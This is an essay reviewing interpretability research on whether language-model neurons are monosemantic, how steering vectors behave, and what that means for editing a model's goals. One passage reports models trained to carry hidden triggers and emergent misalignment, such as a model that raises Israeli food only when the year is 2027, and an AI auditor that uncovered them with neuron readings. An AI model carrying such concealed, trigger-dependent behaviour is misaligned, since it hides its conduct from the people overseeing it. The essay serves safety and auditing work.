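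Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" began detecting "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, also conclude that the mixtures are not random, though they still call them superposition. They found that odd-looking combinations of features transfer between models with different architectures and training, and that they affect behaviour. If two models learned the same strange association, an edit might have the same strange side effect in both. So a side effect that makes no sense to a person is weaker evidence of accidental crowding than it seems.

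For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain the other 2% to 4%. By contrast, in a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The percentages depend on how broadly one defines a job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

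A neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two poles, one for each sign. Even if each pole had only one function, the two functions could be unrelated, and setting the neuron's activation to zero would remove both. An engineer could remove just one by blocking only the positive or only the negative activations.

### How well do short descriptions fit?

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The more detailed measurements come from a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each word fragment to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

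They also traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped these connections into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". Someone editing the model could damage a rare mode without noticing, because tests on ordinary text would seldom trigger it.

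Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour. Using only the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The remaining 27% might include functions that an editor would fail to anticipate. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

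Their results fit earlier work at another organisation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. An engineer might therefore be able to plan an edit without training an SAE, and so avoid the problem of an SAE splitting one feature into several.

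### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron can respond to many inputs and still have one effect on a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John".

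Ablating that neuron to make the model forget the tool could therefore weaken its knowledge of the Gospel. The two subjects are about as unrelated as flattery and tides, so the damage would look like interference, but it would happen because both facts depend on the same neuron.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

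Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the J-lens, a tool that translates activations into words the model might produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) write in *Circuits Updates* that the tool averages measurements of how small changes at one layer affect later ones, and that some of those measurements are very noisy. They describe an improved version. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the original J-lens did worse than the older logit lens, which reads a middle layer as though it were the last one. This was true at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are much smaller and older than Llama, so the result may not carry over. For goal editing, I would worry more about contributions that might not show up as any word, such as a neuron that makes a model slightly more eager to please.

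Single facts turned out to involve many neurons. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the research, says that removing 15 of the 18 tested facts meant changing 44 to 273 neurons per fact. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is still readable despite being spread out. When they interfered with the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The surviving clues still pointed to a great Latin American writer. A model that lost one goal might similarly act on its remaining tendencies rather than end up with no goal.

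Storing facts this way makes shared use almost unavoidable. If a model has 100 concept neurons and identifies each fact by a combination of three, it could distinguish 161,700 facts without giving any neuron a second meaning, but each neuron would take part in 4,851 of them. Two facts with two neurons in common overlap, with a cosine of two thirds, if each fact is treated as a feature, but they only reuse the same features if the concepts are. The same damage can therefore count as interference or as shared use, depending on what one calls a feature.

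### Steering with neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons for safety work by the text that activates them and by what they add, then steered the model with their output vectors. These vectors changed behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. The vectors need no labelled examples, so they could avoid the contamination that put poetry into the flattery vector.

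We cannot tell from successful steering how much else changed. Even a highly specialised neuron's output vector can overlap with other features, just as any other direction can.

They also compared each neuron before and after researchers deliberately trained models to have hidden triggers or emergent misalignment, and found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. This supports the view that a misaligned persona exists before the harmful training begins. It also suggests that ablating neurons to remove a bad trait could damage those neurons' original functions. Reversing the change in what activates them might be safer.

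Neurons can also help auditors find a goal, which they must do before editing it. 新智元 describes a blind test in which Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times each. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it saw only the models' outputs, and in 61% when it could also steer them along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding neuron readings raised this to 75%. One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

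### Doubts about the new measurements

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word fragment if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose with size in the other three families without mixture-of-experts layers, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

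The group adds that Tigges and colleagues left out one expert that is active for every fragment. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the text before the neurons receive it.

None of this shows that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A model could need 286,000 neurons at once even if each had only one function, and the group has yet to test Cammarata's 90% figure. Needing many neurons at once does make edits harder to check, because more components act on each fragment.

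The results may not apply to the most capable models either. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, although the writer expects at least some to transfer. The writer also asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Neurons that look tidy on ordinary web pages could behave differently on these texts. For the same reason, a goal that emerges only in unusual situations would be easy to miss.

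### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if Cammarata is right and every neuron is clean, the residual stream could still be crowded, because the neurons have to communicate through it and it is much narrower. Llama-3.1-8B has about 112 neurons for each dimension of its stream, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. Many neurons may write much the same thing, though, which would reduce the number of separate features.

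In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLPs. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites results from a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which showed fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If that is right, the MLPs did not lack capacity.

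A toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would have shown that neurons can compute in superposition as well as store information in it. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this apparent success to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives direct evidence that components communicating through a narrow stream interfere with each other. The paper, by Anthropic's interpretability researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream. The researchers replaced its MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, then calculated how strongly each component pushes every other component. This "virtual weight" is the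 dot product of the direction one component writes and the direction the other reads.

These weights can't all vary independently. The table from features to possible next fragments has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, but it is the product of two smaller tables with only 2.1 million numbers between them. Setting one entry to a useful value therefore forces others to take values that may be useless.

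For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the strongest direct virtual weight from the fragment "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but it normally does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

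These weights are harmless on text like the training data, but an edit could change that. Steering can activate a feature in contexts where it never occurred during training, or reduce the contributions that used to cancel a bad connection, and a large dormant weight could then affect the model's output. Weight size alone would not identify the dangerous ones, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

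Clean neurons would still give engineers a better way to make some edits. Suppose a flattery neuron is inactive when a user asks about tides, and its output vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the tide direction. Ablating the output vector's direction would remove 9% of the tide readout, while switching off the neuron would remove nothing. The neuron is a more precise target because it is active for flattery but not for everything else that lies along the same direction. This advantage would mostly disappear for a goal that influences nearly every answer, because its neurons would seldom be inactive.

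### One vector, four tasks

Both sides of the argument about neurons usually assume that a direction has a stable meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University rejects that assumption as a basis for safety work. Hewitt tests two parts of it: that adding two features' directions represents both features together, and that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same feature. According to a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations were not linear in this mathematical sense.

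Hewitt trained a single steering vector to perform four tasks, each at a different strength. One task was to make the model's responses negative in sentiment. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards only one task. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well towards a different task. Their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

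The cosine between two directions does not depend on their lengths, so it gives the same prediction at all four strengths, even though the behaviour differs at each. If ordinary edits behave like this, overlap is the wrong measure of risk, and reducing it might not make a goal edit safer.

However, features with fixed directions could produce both results. Suppose three features, A, B and C, are at right angles to each other, and each switches on when its readout exceeds 1. B suppresses A, and C suppresses both. A vector made of one unit of A and half a unit of B, applied at a strength of 1.5, would raise A to 1.5 and B to only 0.75, so only A would switch on. At a strength of 3, B would reach 1.5, switch on and suppress A. Two other vectors might each contain 1.5 units of their own feature, A or B, and 0.6 units of C. Either would work alone, but together they would raise C to 1.2, so C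 would switch on and suppress A and B.

No features overlap in this example, so a wider network would not help. The steering vectors contain more than one feature, and later layers process the result nonlinearly. Hewitt's experiments are strong evidence against treating a working steering vector as a single concept, but weaker evidence that the model has no such concepts. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

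It is also unclear how often this happens by accident. Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these properties, and a space with thousands of dimensions contains many of them. An engineer who averages activations over examples might never find one. In the maze experiments, the cheese and top-right vectors each kept their own effect when researchers applied both together. Hewitt replies that averages are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the output. Hewitt argues that anyone who wants to exclude trained vectors as unnatural should define "natural" and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples.

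For now, engineers would be wise to test a goal edit at the exact strength they plan to use, since good results at half that strength may not carry over. They would also need to test edits in combination, because Hewitt's second experiment shows that even two edits together can have an effect that neither has alone. Ten edits that each passed alone could be combined in 1,013 ways.
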